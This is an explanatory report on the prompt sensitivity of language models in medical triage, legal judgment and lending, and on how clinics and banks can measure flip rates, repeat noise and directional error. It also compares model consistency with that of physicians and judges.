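Researchers can examine the internal workings of open models, but not those of GPT or Claude. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B on the same 60 cases to test whether a request for a letter changes how a model represents the case or only how it converts the case into an answer.

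The first analysis used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into thousands of separate signals, to pick out a few that respond to medical text. These signals were active while the model read the case but inactive when it chose an answer letter.

They then trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether emergency care was acceptable in a given case. The table shows the probability that the classifier ranks a case where emergency care was acceptable above one where it was not. Chance is 0.5.

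| Model | While reading the case | Just before a letter | Just before free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.95–0.96 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

Information about urgency was therefore almost fully available while the models read the case, but less so just before they answered. This fits the idea that a model can detect an emergency and still select the wrong answer letter.

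The result supports that idea less than it first seems to. These models process text from left to right, and the instruction to choose a letter came after the case. Their internal activity while reading the case therefore had to be the same in both formats, as the researchers note. The signal also weakened about as much before a free-text answer as before a letter, so the weakening alone cannot explain why the two formats gave different results. Free text may give a model more chances to draw on the case as it writes, while a letter commits it at once, but the study did not test this.

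The format's effect on accuracy also varied between the models. Gemma 3 4B was 17 points more accurate when it answered in free text than when it answered with a letter. Gemma 3 12B was 10 points less accurate in free text and Qwen was 7 points less accurate, though the difference for Qwen could be chance. For Gemma 3 4B, the researchers traced the problem to how the letters were assigned. When they tried all 23 other ways of matching the four letters to the four levels of care, its accuracy by letter averaged 69.8%, up from 55.0% and close to the 71.7% it achieved in free text. The other two models' accuracy fell by less than 3 points. Gemma 3 4B had therefore lost about 15 points to an irrelevant feature of the prompt, which is a weakness in the model even though a test designer chose the feature.

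To find what makes the answer change, Fraile Navarro and colleagues also altered the signals most closely tied to the format. This changed at most 2 of 60 answers, so they treat the signals as indicators of what the model has registered and leave the cause open.

### Why small changes can have large effects

A different explanation concerns how models combine words. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, break down a model's score for the correct answer into contributions from groups of words. The score is v = log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct answer. To find the contribution of a group, they hide different words and see how the score changes. For the two words in "green hand", an idiom for a beginner, the calculation is:

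I(green, hand) = v(both) − v(green only) − v(hand only) + v(neither)

Suppose the score is 0 with both words hidden, 0.1 with only "green" visible, 0.2 with only "hand" visible and 1.5 with both. The joint contribution is then 1.5 − 0.1 − 0.2 + 0 = 1.2. Neither word raises the score much on its own, so most of the effect comes from the combination. The same calculation extends to larger groups of words, and the contributions of all the groups add up exactly to the full score.

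One of their examples asks which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template changed the model's answer from the correct one, dogs, to a wrong one. The contribution of "lay" and "eggs" barely fell, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the contribution of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" together fell from 0.52 to −0.06. The model still connected the words about eggs, but no longer combined them with the negation in the way that had supported the correct answer. This may be relevant to the insurance study, in which adding "not" to the question caused some of the largest shifts.

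In the models studied, larger groups of words were generally less stable than smaller ones. When a template change altered the answer, about half of the important contributions switched between supporting and opposing the correct answer. Many contributions changed considerably even when the answer stayed the same. A model that passes a test with two versions of a prompt might therefore fail with a third.

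Qin and colleagues compared 50 open models and found that instruction training, larger size, worked examples in the prompt, and a design that uses the whole network for every word reduced this instability. They did not show that the internal changes cause harm. Contributions can change and still cancel out, leaving the answer a patient sees unchanged. The decomposition also fits any score exactly, so it describes where a change occurs without explaining why the model learned such fragile combinations. One possible reason is the training on ordinary text discussed earlier.

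### Newer models

The newest models are mostly steadier when wording changes, as expected if size and training reduce sensitivity. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) tested models that interpret medical images together with written information, using four equivalent wordings in different styles of clinical documentation. In its harder setting, agreement between the wordings was 0.964 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.947 for GPT-5, where 1 is perfect. The predictions of weaker open models could change substantially. The results for the two newer models match the legal follow-up that found GPT-5 relatively robust to rewording, and the 2026 audit in which names had no significant effect on current models.

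A hospital or bank that chooses a small open model to keep data on its own computers may find it more sensitive to irrelevant prompt features than the results for leading models suggest. For instance, option order still mattered for the open and specialised models in the October 2026 comparison.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published by Google researchers in November, is the broadest recent test of consistency. It contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants. Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and variants. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's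 First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

Much of the drop could be random error across repeated tries, so it does not show that irrelevant features changed 14% of the answers. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, would get all four tries right only 89% of the time. The variants also change the objects or layout as well as the wording, so the correct answer may change, unlike in a matched pair where the edit should not affect it. The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, which makes the set harder for models than a random sample of easy questions.

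The exam does show that the best current models are still inconsistent, even on tasks that most people can do. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped much less with images than with text. This is mildly encouraging for a clinic that wants to sort typed messages. It is less encouraging for a clinic that wants a model to read photographs of rashes, or for a bank whose loan files include scanned statements, because the models' remaining errors are concentrated in images.

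## How should sensitivity be measured?

Published flip rates describe other people's models, prompts and cases, so a hospital or bank that wants to know how sensitive its own system is has to run its own test. Take a clinic whose system reads patients' messages and decides whether each patient should come in or stay at home. The clinic could proceed as follows:

1. Choose features that vary in the messages it really receives.
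2. Build matched pairs that differ in one feature at a time.
3. Ask clinicians to check that no edit changed anything material.
4. Send every version at least twice, to measure repeat noise.
5. Score the decision that the clinic would act on.
6. Report the results separately for each feature and each direction of error.

The first step keeps the clinic from testing edits that its patients would never make. In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 2,697 questions that patients had sent to an online medical service. Of these, 99.6% were in the first person, whereas exam questions usually describe the patient in the third person. The labels also covered emotional tone, irrelevant details and the patient's guess at the diagnosis. A clinic could count the same features in a sample of its own patients' messages and start by testing the most common ones.

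Changing only one feature at a time takes care. One of the edited bribery cases from Chen and colleagues adds an intermediary, a benefit and a surrender to the police at once. If a model then names the wrong statutes, researchers can't tell which of the additions it missed.

For the third step, clinicians can answer both versions without knowing which messages form a pair. If their answers differ, the clinic should set the pair aside, because either the edit changed something material or the case was too close to call.

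### Four measures

Once the answers are in, the clinic can calculate four figures for each feature.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Flip rate | pairs with different decisions ÷ all pairs |
| Accuracy spread | highest accuracy of any version − lowest accuracy of any version |
| Worst-case accuracy | cases decided correctly in every version ÷ all cases |
| Directional error | (cases newly under-triaged − cases no longer under-triaged) ÷ all cases |

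A bank would replace "under-triaged" with "wrongly refused" or whatever error worries it most.

Suppose the clinic tests its system on 1,000 messages, and the system decides 900 correctly. After the edit, 60 of the correct decisions become wrong and 60 of the wrong ones become correct.

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 840 | 60 |
| Wrong before | 60 | 40 |

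Accuracy is 90% on both versions, so the accuracy spread is zero. However, 120 of the 1,000 decisions differ between versions, a flip rate of 12%, and the system is right about both versions in 840 cases, a worst-case accuracy of 84%. When the clinic sends identical prompts twice, 4% of the decisions differ, so the excess flip rate is 8 percentage points.

None of these figures shows who was harmed. Suppose that 50 of the 60 new errors kept home a patient who needed a visit, and the other 10 were unnecessary visits. Suppose also that 50 of the 60 corrected errors had been unnecessary visits, and the other 10 had kept home a patient who needed one. The edit would then add 50 cases of under-triage and remove 10, so 40 more patients in every thousand would wrongly stay at home. That is a directional error of 4 points, with no change in accuracy.

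The clinic should report accuracy next to the flip rate, because accuracy limits how high the flip rate can be. If each case has a single correct answer, every flip means that at least one of the two decisions was wrong, so the flip rate can't exceed twice the average error rate. A system that is 98% accurate can flip on at most 4% of pairs, while one that is 80% accurate can flip on up to 40%. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives a similar limit for reordered multiple-choice questions, K(1 − A), where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. Models with higher accuracy on one set of questions also had lower flip rates on other questions, which the arithmetic alone wouldn't guarantee, with rank correlations between −0.89 and −0.98. A low flip rate may therefore only reflect easy test cases.

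### Why repeat noise can be subtracted

Subtracting 4 from 12 looks crude, but for a two-way decision it has an exact meaning. Take one message. Let p1 be the chance that the system answers "come in" to the original, and p2 the chance that it does so for the edited version. If the answers are independent, the two versions get different decisions with probability:

p1(1 − p2) + p2(1 − p1) = p1 + p2 − 2p1p2

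The original, sent twice, gets two different decisions with probability 2p1(1 − p1), and the edited version with probability 2p2(1 − p2). The average of these two is:

p1 + p2 − p1² − p2²

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves:

p1² − 2p1p2 + p2² = (p1 − p2)²

The excess flip rate is the mean of (p1 − p2)² over all messages. It is zero only if the edit leaves the chances unchanged for every message.

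For example, if an edit lowers the chance of "come in" from 0.9 to 0.6, an answer to the original and an answer to the edited version will disagree 42% of the time. Two answers to the original will disagree 18% of the time and two answers to the edited version 48%, for an average of 33%. The 42% rate exceeds this average by 9 percentage points, or 0.09, which is the square of the 0.3 drop in probability.

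The clinic has to repeat both versions. In this example, it would calculate an excess of 24 points if it repeated only the original and −6 points if it repeated only the edited version. Gourabathina and colleagues subtracted only the noise of the original messages, so their excess flip rates could be somewhat too high if the edits made the models less certain.

Because the formula squares the change, different situations can produce the same result. An excess of 8 points could mean that the edit completely reversed the decision for 80 patients in 1,000 and had no effect on the rest, or that it shifted the probability of a given decision by about 28 points for every patient. Sending a few hundred of the messages ten or twenty times each would distinguish these cases.

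A clinic should test a model at the randomness setting it will use with patients. Setting randomness to zero removes repeat noise, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this unless the model will also run at zero in use. At zero, a model always gives its most likely answer, so a tiny shift in probability counts as a complete reversal in a close case, while a large shift in a clear case may not show up at all. At the normal setting, the excess flip rate reflects the size of each shift.

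### An anxious sentence in exam questions

Li and colleagues ran a pilot experiment in which random variation between repeated runs could account for much of the result. They gave GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model, 949 diagnosis questions from a medical exam, without the answer options. They then added a sentence saying the patient was extremely worried and believed the matter was urgent. They ran each version five times at a randomness setting of 0.7, and another model marked the answers.

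The added sentence changed whether the answer was correct in 13.6% of cases, but accuracy fell only from 59.9% to 58.7%. Therefore, about 7.4% of answers went from right to wrong and 6.2% from wrong to right.

The 13.6% is a raw rate, with no repeat noise subtracted. If the model was effectively tossing a coin on 27% of the questions and was certain about the rest, repeating the unedited questions would change about 13.6% of the results. That much noise is plausible at this randomness setting. GPT-4o's repeat noise on split court decisions was between 4% and 23% even at a setting of zero, though those cases were chosen for being close. Changes from right to wrong were also nearly as common as changes from wrong to right, which fits random variation.

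Some of the effect is probably real, however. On a second, harder set of 921 questions, the anxious sentence changed whether the answer was correct in 13.4% of cases, while deleting the patient's test results changed it in only 9.6%. On average, correctness differs between two versions of a question at least as often as it differs between repeated runs of the same version, so random variation between runs could account for at most about 9.6% in the deletion comparison. If answers to the anxious version varied no more between runs, the edit itself caused at least about 4 points of the 13.4%.

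The edit may also have added more than anxiety. In the example that Li and colleagues print, the original ends with "What is the most likely diagnosis?", while the anxious version has "Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?", although no list follows. If other questions had the same flaw, the pilot measured the effect of a confusing question as well as the effect of a patient's anxiety.

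### Is it the feature or any change of words?

After subtracting repeat noise, the clinic knows that an edit had an effect, but not why. Changing "man" to "woman" changes the wording as well as the patient's sex, and some models react to almost any change in wording. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model, on 919 medical exam cases. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers, while paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%.

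The effect of an edit can be compared with that of a harmless paraphrase that alters about as many words. When the experiment on gender and style in *The MedPerturb Dataset* was reanalysed this way, only 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant. Similarly, in the 2025 patient-message study, swapping gender changed only slightly more home-care decisions than adding stray spaces did, which leaves little effect that is specific to gender.

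This weakens the claim that these models treat women differently from men. But a paraphrase is an irrelevant edit too, and a patient is no better off if their advice depends on phrasing rather than gender. The clinic should subtract repeat noise to measure how sensitive its system is, and compare with paraphrases to find out which features affect the advice.

Flip rates are also a weak tool for finding discrimination, because they ignore direction. If half the swaps turn men into women and the other half turn women into men, a bias against women lowers some scores and raises others. Yang and colleagues solve this by coding one direction as +1 and the other as −1 and fitting the equation:

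change in the model's output = β × direction + error

A β of zero means that neither sex gains on average. The method showed a clear gender bias when a model had to guess people's occupations from short biographies.

If a system reports the probability of each answer, the clinic can also compare those probabilities directly. Yang and colleagues found that this detects effects far more easily than flip rates do, because it picks up changes too small to alter the decision, such as a drop from 95% to 85%. For chat models, though, comparing probabilities has the same weakness as rigid scoring.

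### Systems that never flip

A program that tells every patient to come in will never change its answer when irrelevant details change, so the clinic also needs to test edits that should change the answer. For example, it could change "I have vomited twice" to "I have vomited blood twice" in a message that would otherwise justify staying at home. Clinicians should write down the correct answer to each edited message before the test.

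The table compares three imaginary systems.

| System | Flip rate | Repeat noise | Excess flip rate | Changed after a should-change edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "come in" | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 50% |
| Mostly follows the symptoms | 5% | 3% | 2 points | 92% |

The two useless systems have the best excess flip rates. Only the edits that should change the answer show that the first is useless, while the variation across repeated runs of the same prompt shows that the second is.

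Chen and colleagues define two scores. Invariance is the share of should-not-change edits that leave the answer the same, and change alignment is the share of should-change edits that change it. A changed answer can still be wrong, so they also count how often the model reaches the correct new answer. Their dataset has 8,000 pairs of criminal cases and lists the statutes that apply before and after each edit. In one pair, the suspect's surrender makes an additional article of Chinese criminal law apply. GPT-5.2 named exactly the right statutes after 69% of should-change edits, and the version with a logic solver did so after 77%.

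Edits can also vary in strength. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) treats the flip rate as a function of edit strength. The rate should be low for a paraphrase and high for a change that undermines the reasoning. A clinic could similarly make a symptom worse in steps and check whether the model's advice changes roughly where clinicians would change theirs.

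### Agreement with itself

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), the largest test that corrects for repeat noise, studied models that mark other models' work. It gave 880 items to 25 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3, but none from OpenAI. Each model judged every item four times, twice under each of two wordings. For example, one instruction began "Is this statement factually correct?" and its counterpart began "Is the following statement accurate?"

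Their score is the model's agreement between the two wordings minus its agreement with itself on identical prompts. The excess flip rate is this score with the sign reversed. It averaged 5.7 points for judging facts, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses, 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages, and 18.1 for rating a text's coherence from 1 to 5.

Much of that last figure comes from the five-point scale. When the researchers merged the five ratings into "high" and "low", the excess fell to 7.4 points, since most of the changes had been between neighbouring ratings. A clinic that sorts patients into four levels of urgency should therefore expect more flips than one that only decides whether a patient comes in. It should also report separately how many flips change whether a patient stays home or comes in.

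The algebra for two-way decisions extends to decisions with more than two possible answers, where the excess flip rate is half the sum of the squared changes in the answers' probabilities. Since almost any edit changes these probabilities slightly, the true excess is rarely exactly zero. A large enough test will therefore find a statistically significant effect for nearly every feature, so the size of the effect matters more than its significance.

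A small excess can also be misleading. If a model always gives one answer before an edit and the opposite answer after it, the excess is 100 points. If noise makes the model give the first answer 70% of the time before the edit and 30% of the time after it, the excess falls to 16 points, although the model has become less reliable. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions where a model gives the same answer to the same prompt less than 90% of the time, which ruled out 11 of their 98 results.

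Refusals should be counted as a separate category. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 24.7% of the requests to compare passages about COVID-19, while Haiku refused none of them. A clinic that dropped refusals from its test would overlook patients who get no advice.

A badly built test can also create flips. In an earlier version of the project, which the researchers withdrew, one instruction asked whether a text contained errors, so "yes" meant the opposite of what it meant elsewhere. Models that answered both questions correctly therefore appeared to contradict themselves, and the flip rate was nearly the same for every model. If very different models all have the same flip rate, the clinic should check the test before attributing the flips to the models.

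### How many wordings to try

Two wordings are enough to calculate a flip rate, but they may not be typical. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, used 12 wordings per question on models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5, which newer ones have since replaced. Their index, the PromptSensiScore, compares every possible pair of wordings:

S = sum of |Y(i) − Y(j)| over all pairs ÷ number of pairs

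Here Y is 1 if the answer under a wording is correct and 0 if it is wrong. With 12 wordings there are 66 pairs. If a model answers a question incorrectly under three wordings, 27 pairs disagree, and S is 0.41 for that question. The index averages S over all questions, so it is a flip rate for correctness between two wordings picked at random. It misses changes from one wrong answer to another and does not subtract the variation that occurs when the same wording is repeated. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) also calculates a flip rate for each case, which lets a hospital see which records are unstable.

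Testing many wordings on every case takes a lot of computation. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) introduces PromptEval, which tests a small fraction of the combinations of question and wording and estimates the rest statistically. It could estimate the range of accuracy across 100 wordings of a large general exam with the computation needed to test two wordings on the whole exam. The estimates include the median accuracy and the accuracy under unusually bad wordings, which helps a hospital choose a prompt but does not show which patients' answers would change with the wording.

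Worst-case accuracy tends to fall as the number of wordings grows, even if the errors are purely random. The result therefore means little unless the clinic states how many wordings it tried and compares the result with worst-case accuracy over the same number of repeats of a single wording.

### Margins of error

In the worked example, the 95% confidence interval for the 8-point excess runs from roughly 6 to 10 points if the 1,000 messages are unrelated, but test messages often are related. If the clinic wrote ten versions each of 100 messages, and all ten versions of a message gave the same result, it would have only 100 independent cases, and the interval would run from about 1 to 15 points.

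The remedy is to treat all versions of a message as one cluster. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that clustering by passage roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, does the calculation by resampling whole clusters. It also corrects for testing many features at once, which matters because a clinic that tests 20 harmless features at the usual 5% level should expect one to look harmful by chance.

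Clustering also affects the margin of error for the anxious-sentence result. Li and colleagues counted each of the five runs of a question as a separate observation and reported 13.6% plus or minus 0.5 points. Even if all 4,745 answers were independent, the margin would be about 1 point. If the five runs of each question tended to agree, it could be as large as 2.2 points.

Related models cause a similar problem for claims about models in general. The 25 models in the study by Bellibatlu and colleagues came from eight developers, one of which supplied seven. After the researchers allowed for models sharing a developer, only the results for coherence and facts were still clearly above 2 points, the smallest effect they considered meaningful. A clinic testing a single system doesn't have this problem.

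Adding new cases improves an estimate more than repeating the same ones. In an example by Miller, averaging two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the accuracy estimate by a third, and averaging six cuts it by five-ninths. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. After two or three runs of each version, most clinics would learn more by adding new messages.

### Errors by model judges

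A clinic with thousands of free-text answers to score usually uses another model as the judge. If the judge mislabels 3% of answers at random, it will wrongly count 5.8% of the pairs with unchanged advice as flips.

If the same judge scores the repeats, repeat noise includes the same scoring mistakes, so subtracting it removes most of them. Subtraction doesn't remove mistakes that the edit causes. For example, a system might answer anxious patients more gently, and the judge might take "I'd feel happier if someone saw you today" for optional advice. Clinicians should therefore score a sample of answers to both the original and the edited messages, without knowing which is which.

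Language models used as judges are also sensitive to wording. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to judge the same texts under opposite questions, such as whether an answer was truthful and whether it was not truthful. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini contradicted themselves on just under 6% of items on average, and Llama 3.1 8B on 24%. Small models like Llama 3.1 8B are tempting as judges because they are cheap. Negation is a harder test than ordinary rewording, but a clinic can at least give the judge identical instructions for every answer.

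The clinic can correct for the judge's errors by using a set of answers that people have also scored, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. Suppose the judge correctly identifies 90% of the answers that tell a patient to stay at home, but also wrongly puts 5% of the other answers in that category. If it puts 20% of all answers there, the true share is about (20 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 17.6%. The correction depends on the quality of the human scores and on their number. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that with few of them, both the corrected figure and its margin of error can become unstable.

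### Testing the whole product

Patients use a model through a product that adds instructions, may look up documents, and often passes the answer to other software. The dispute over ChatGPT Health has shown how much the form of the answer alone can matter.

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the difference for Claude Haiku 4.5. They sent it each item directly, then ran the same items through software for AI agents, which submitted them in batches of fifty and gave no control over randomness.

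| Task | How the model ran | Flip rate | Repeat noise | Excess flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging facts | directly | 4.4% | 0.0% | 4.4 points |
| Judging facts | in agent software | 10.0% | 9.0% | 1.0 point |
| Rating coherence | directly | 20.8% | 0.2% | 20.6 points |
| Rating coherence | in agent software | 44.0% | 31.6% | 12.4 points |

The agent software made the model's ratings change more than twice as often, even though it lowered the excess flip rate. A clinic should report the flip rate and the repeat noise as well as the difference between them, because wrong advice harms a patient whether it comes from an irrelevant prompt feature or from random variation.

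This was one model in one piece of software, so other products may behave differently. The safest test submits messages through the form patients use and records the output, whether that is a text, a category or an appointment. The clinic should also record the exact model version with every answer, because suppliers sometimes update a model without changing its name, and the old flip rates may not hold for the new version.

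## Are doctors, judges and loan officers any steadier?

A clinic that measures an excess flip rate of 8 points also needs to know how often the nurses and doctors who now sort its messages would change their advice for the same irrelevant reasons. The 2026 triage benchmark by Gourabathina and colleagues tests both physicians and models for this.

### Ten physicians and five models

The researchers collected 1,954 cases, made up of Reddit health questions, messages from cancer patients, short clinical scenarios and exam-style cases. They used GPT-4o to swap or remove the patient's gender and, in the Reddit and cancer messages, also to make the tone more colourful or less certain. Including the originals, this gave 6,232 scenarios. For each one, the reader decided whether the patient should manage the problem at home, come in, or receive a test or referral.

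Ten physicians, with an average of 12 years' experience, gave 7,356 sets of answers on 2,454 of the scenarios. Three physicians read each scenario, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The majority answer to the original version counted as correct. The five models all date from 2024 or 2025.

The table shows accuracy on the original cases and the change in percentage points after an edit. The third column covers all the Reddit posts that physicians read. The last column averages the four edits, using only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same.

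| | Accuracy on originals | Change, colourful Reddit posts | Change, stable cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | −5.0 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −10.1 | −3.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −5.3 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −14.4 | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −12.0 | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −5.3 | −1.3 |

GPT-4o matched the physicians on the original cases but lost twice as much accuracy as they did when patients wrote more colourfully. In the stable cases, its accuracy fell by about 5 points when the tone changed and about 2 points after the gender edits. MedGemma's small loss is not a reason to prefer it, because always giving the most common answer would have been right about 84 to 86% of the time.

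DeepSeek's accuracy on clinic visits fell by 21 to 24 points after each of the four edits. If gender or tone were responsible, the drops would probably differ more. Something all the edited versions share, such as GPT-4o's rewriting, may explain part of the drop.

### How the choice of cases affects the comparison

The researchers discarded between 9% and 27% of cases, depending on the edit and the question, to exclude edits that had changed the medical meaning. In every remaining case, at least two of the three physicians gave the correct answer both before and after the edit. The physicians' accuracy could therefore change only when a unanimous vote became split or a split vote became unanimous, while a model could change its answer completely. If the researchers had instead kept only the cases in which GPT-4o's answer stayed the same, GPT-4o's measured change would have been zero and the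 physicians would have looked less stable than the model.

The comparison on all the Reddit posts has the opposite bias. The answer key came from the physicians' own votes on the original posts, which gave them an advantage on those posts that disappeared when different physicians read the edited ones. Some of their 5-point fall would probably have occurred even if the new physicians had read the originals.

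GPT-4o, Qwen and DeepSeek lost more than the physicians on both comparisons, so neither bias easily explains the difference. The evidence against MedGemma and Llama is weaker, because they lost barely more than the physicians on the colourful posts. Llama did lose more when the tone was uncertain (7.3 points against 2.9).

The physicians' reported starting accuracy of 90.5% is a little doubtful because it is hard to reconcile with how often they agreed. Pairs of physicians agreed on 92.7% of the original answers, so the average physician should have matched the majority about 96% of the time.

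Physicians in the benchmark were 2.5 points less accurate about tests and referrals when the original patient was a woman. The gap was still 2.2 points after the edit changed those women to men. If the patient's stated sex had caused the gap, it should have reversed, so the women's cases were probably just harder. The same reasoning applies to MedGemma, which was 8.5 points less accurate about clinic visits for women before the edit and 5.5 points less accurate for the same cases after it.

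The models might do better in a comparison run today, because newer ones are mostly steadier. The US physicians also had an easier task than sorting messages at the end of a night shift, since they were paid $200 an hour to read typed cases.

### Judges and sympathetic defendants

In one experiment, judges responded more strongly to an irrelevant feature. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. They varied a weak precedent and legally irrelevant personal characteristics of the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. The judges' written reasons didn't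 mention the defendants' characteristics.

GPT-4o did the reverse when Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave it the same case in *Judge AI*. Precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy did not. An earlier paper, *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), reports that the decisions of 91 law students also followed the law and not their sympathies.

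In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) argue that experienced judges know when strict adherence to precedent would be unjust, and that a model which decides like a student probably lacks that skill. They don't conclude that GPT-4o is the better judge. If they are right, sympathy is a relevant feature, and the law sometimes treats it as one. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, points out that judges must consider a defendant's background at sentencing.

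The argument is less convincing for this appeal, which was about a point of law. If the judges had departed from precedent on principle, we would expect at least some of them to defend doing so in their reasons. Not all judges see their role this way, either. In *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (Norton and Rapoport, 2025), bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton says she would "hold [her] nose" and follow the law even if it compelled her to create a bad precedent.

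The size of the sympathy effect is also uncertain. With only about 15 judges per defendant, the true gap could be anywhere from roughly 15 to 75 percentage points, around a measured gap of 45. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) reports a similar experiment with 299 judges from seven countries. It estimated that irrelevant characteristics of the defendant mattered more than precedent, whose effect it could barely detect. But *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) found no evidence of a sympathy effect in a preregistered experiment in which 61 federal judges decided a car accident case.

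Posner has since tested newer models on which state's law should apply to a car accident. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro applied the rules without error, while human judges were inconsistent and made occasional mistakes. These questions have textbook answers. For close calls, Posner would still prefer a human to decide "so we can argue about it."

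A model that ignores sympathy can still be unsteady in other respects. Fabricated legal authority and pressure to reach a particular verdict changed most of GPT-5.2's lists of statutes in the Chinese criminal cases.

### The same case before different judges

A defendant usually cannot choose the judge, so differences between judges affect the outcome much as random variation between repeated runs affects a model's answer. Mahari and Lera (2024), in *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments*, studied 112,312 US civil lawsuits that courts had assigned to judges at random. Judges' biographies helped predict the decisions, which should not happen if only the facts and the law mattered.

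Models vary less than human professionals in some tests. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, 123 retired judges and versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude passed sentence in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences differed from one another significantly less than the judges' did. The models were more consistent but not necessarily fairer, because their sentences could all be too harsh.

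These comparisons again depend on the choice of cases. On the 500 split federal appeals, two runs of GPT-4o would have disagreed at most 23% of the time. In a two-to-one decision, two judges picked at random from the panel disagree 67% of the time. GPT-4o looks much steadier than the judges only because the researchers selected appeals in which a judge had dissented. The triage benchmark's stable cases favored the physicians instead, since they were the cases on which the physicians' majority answer had not changed.

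Some influences on judges are as trivial as stray spaces in a prompt. Daniel Chen, in *Implicit Egoism and Prejudice*, examined three million sentencing decisions and found longer sentences when the judge and the defendant had the same first initial. Sentences were 8% longer in New Orleans between 1988 and 1999, which would add almost five months to a five-year sentence, and 2% longer in Chile between 2014 and 2019. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017), in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, review a wide range of experiments and field studies and conclude that sympathy and the demographic characteristics of judges and litigants affect decisions.

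### Loan officers

In lending, several older models showed much larger racial gaps than the 1 to 2 percentage points estimated for real lenders. The figures aren't directly comparable because the models in Agarwal's study were given no credit scores and evaluated only applications that lenders had already denied.

The lenders' gap also comes from records of real decisions, so unrecorded differences between applicants could hide some discrimination or make it appear where there was none. Loan officers are probably steadier than the small models of 2024, but it is unclear whether they are steadier than current models, in which the 2026 audit found no significant effect of names.

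### Scattered errors and repeated errors

Lenders can do more harm when their errors fall on the same people, even if each lender's error rate stays the same. If each of three lenders wrongly refuses 20% of sound applicants and their errors are independent, only 0.8% of sound applicants will be refused by all three. If all three use the same model with the same prompt, an applicant refused by the first lender will be refused by the others too, and 20% of sound applicants will get no loan.

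Chen's finding about initials is an example of scattered error. A defendant whose name starts with M gets a longer sentence only from a judge whose name also starts with M, so the courts as a whole don't punish any one letter. By contrast, a model that reacts to a neighbourhood does so wherever it is used. The scatter doesn't help a defendant who gets the wrong judge, because errors cancel for an individual only if there is an appeal or a second opinion.

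Using several models may not help enough, because they can make the same errors. In the swallowing case, four of the five models stopped recommending a visit after the same small edit, so a patient who compared two chatbots' advice would probably have been falsely reassured by both.

One experiment suggests that the size of the shift in answers depends more on the particular prompt edit for models than for people. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, asked members of the public and five open models from 2023 and 2024 to rate how offensive comments were and to name the emotion in a text. They changed the instructions and measured how far the distribution of answers shifted, on a scale where 0 means no change. The shift averaged 0.32 for people and was nearly the same for every edit (standard deviation 0.03), while for models it averaged 0.22 but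 depended heavily on the edit (standard deviation 0.14).

Much of the human figure probably reflects ordinary disagreement, since only ten people answered each version, and they were different people each time. The models were fairly consistent until a particular edit changed their answers. Edits that affected one model also tended to affect the others, especially in the emotion task. Reversing the order of the labels did significantly change people's ratings of offensiveness, but in other tests, changes in order and typing errors usually affected the models more than people.

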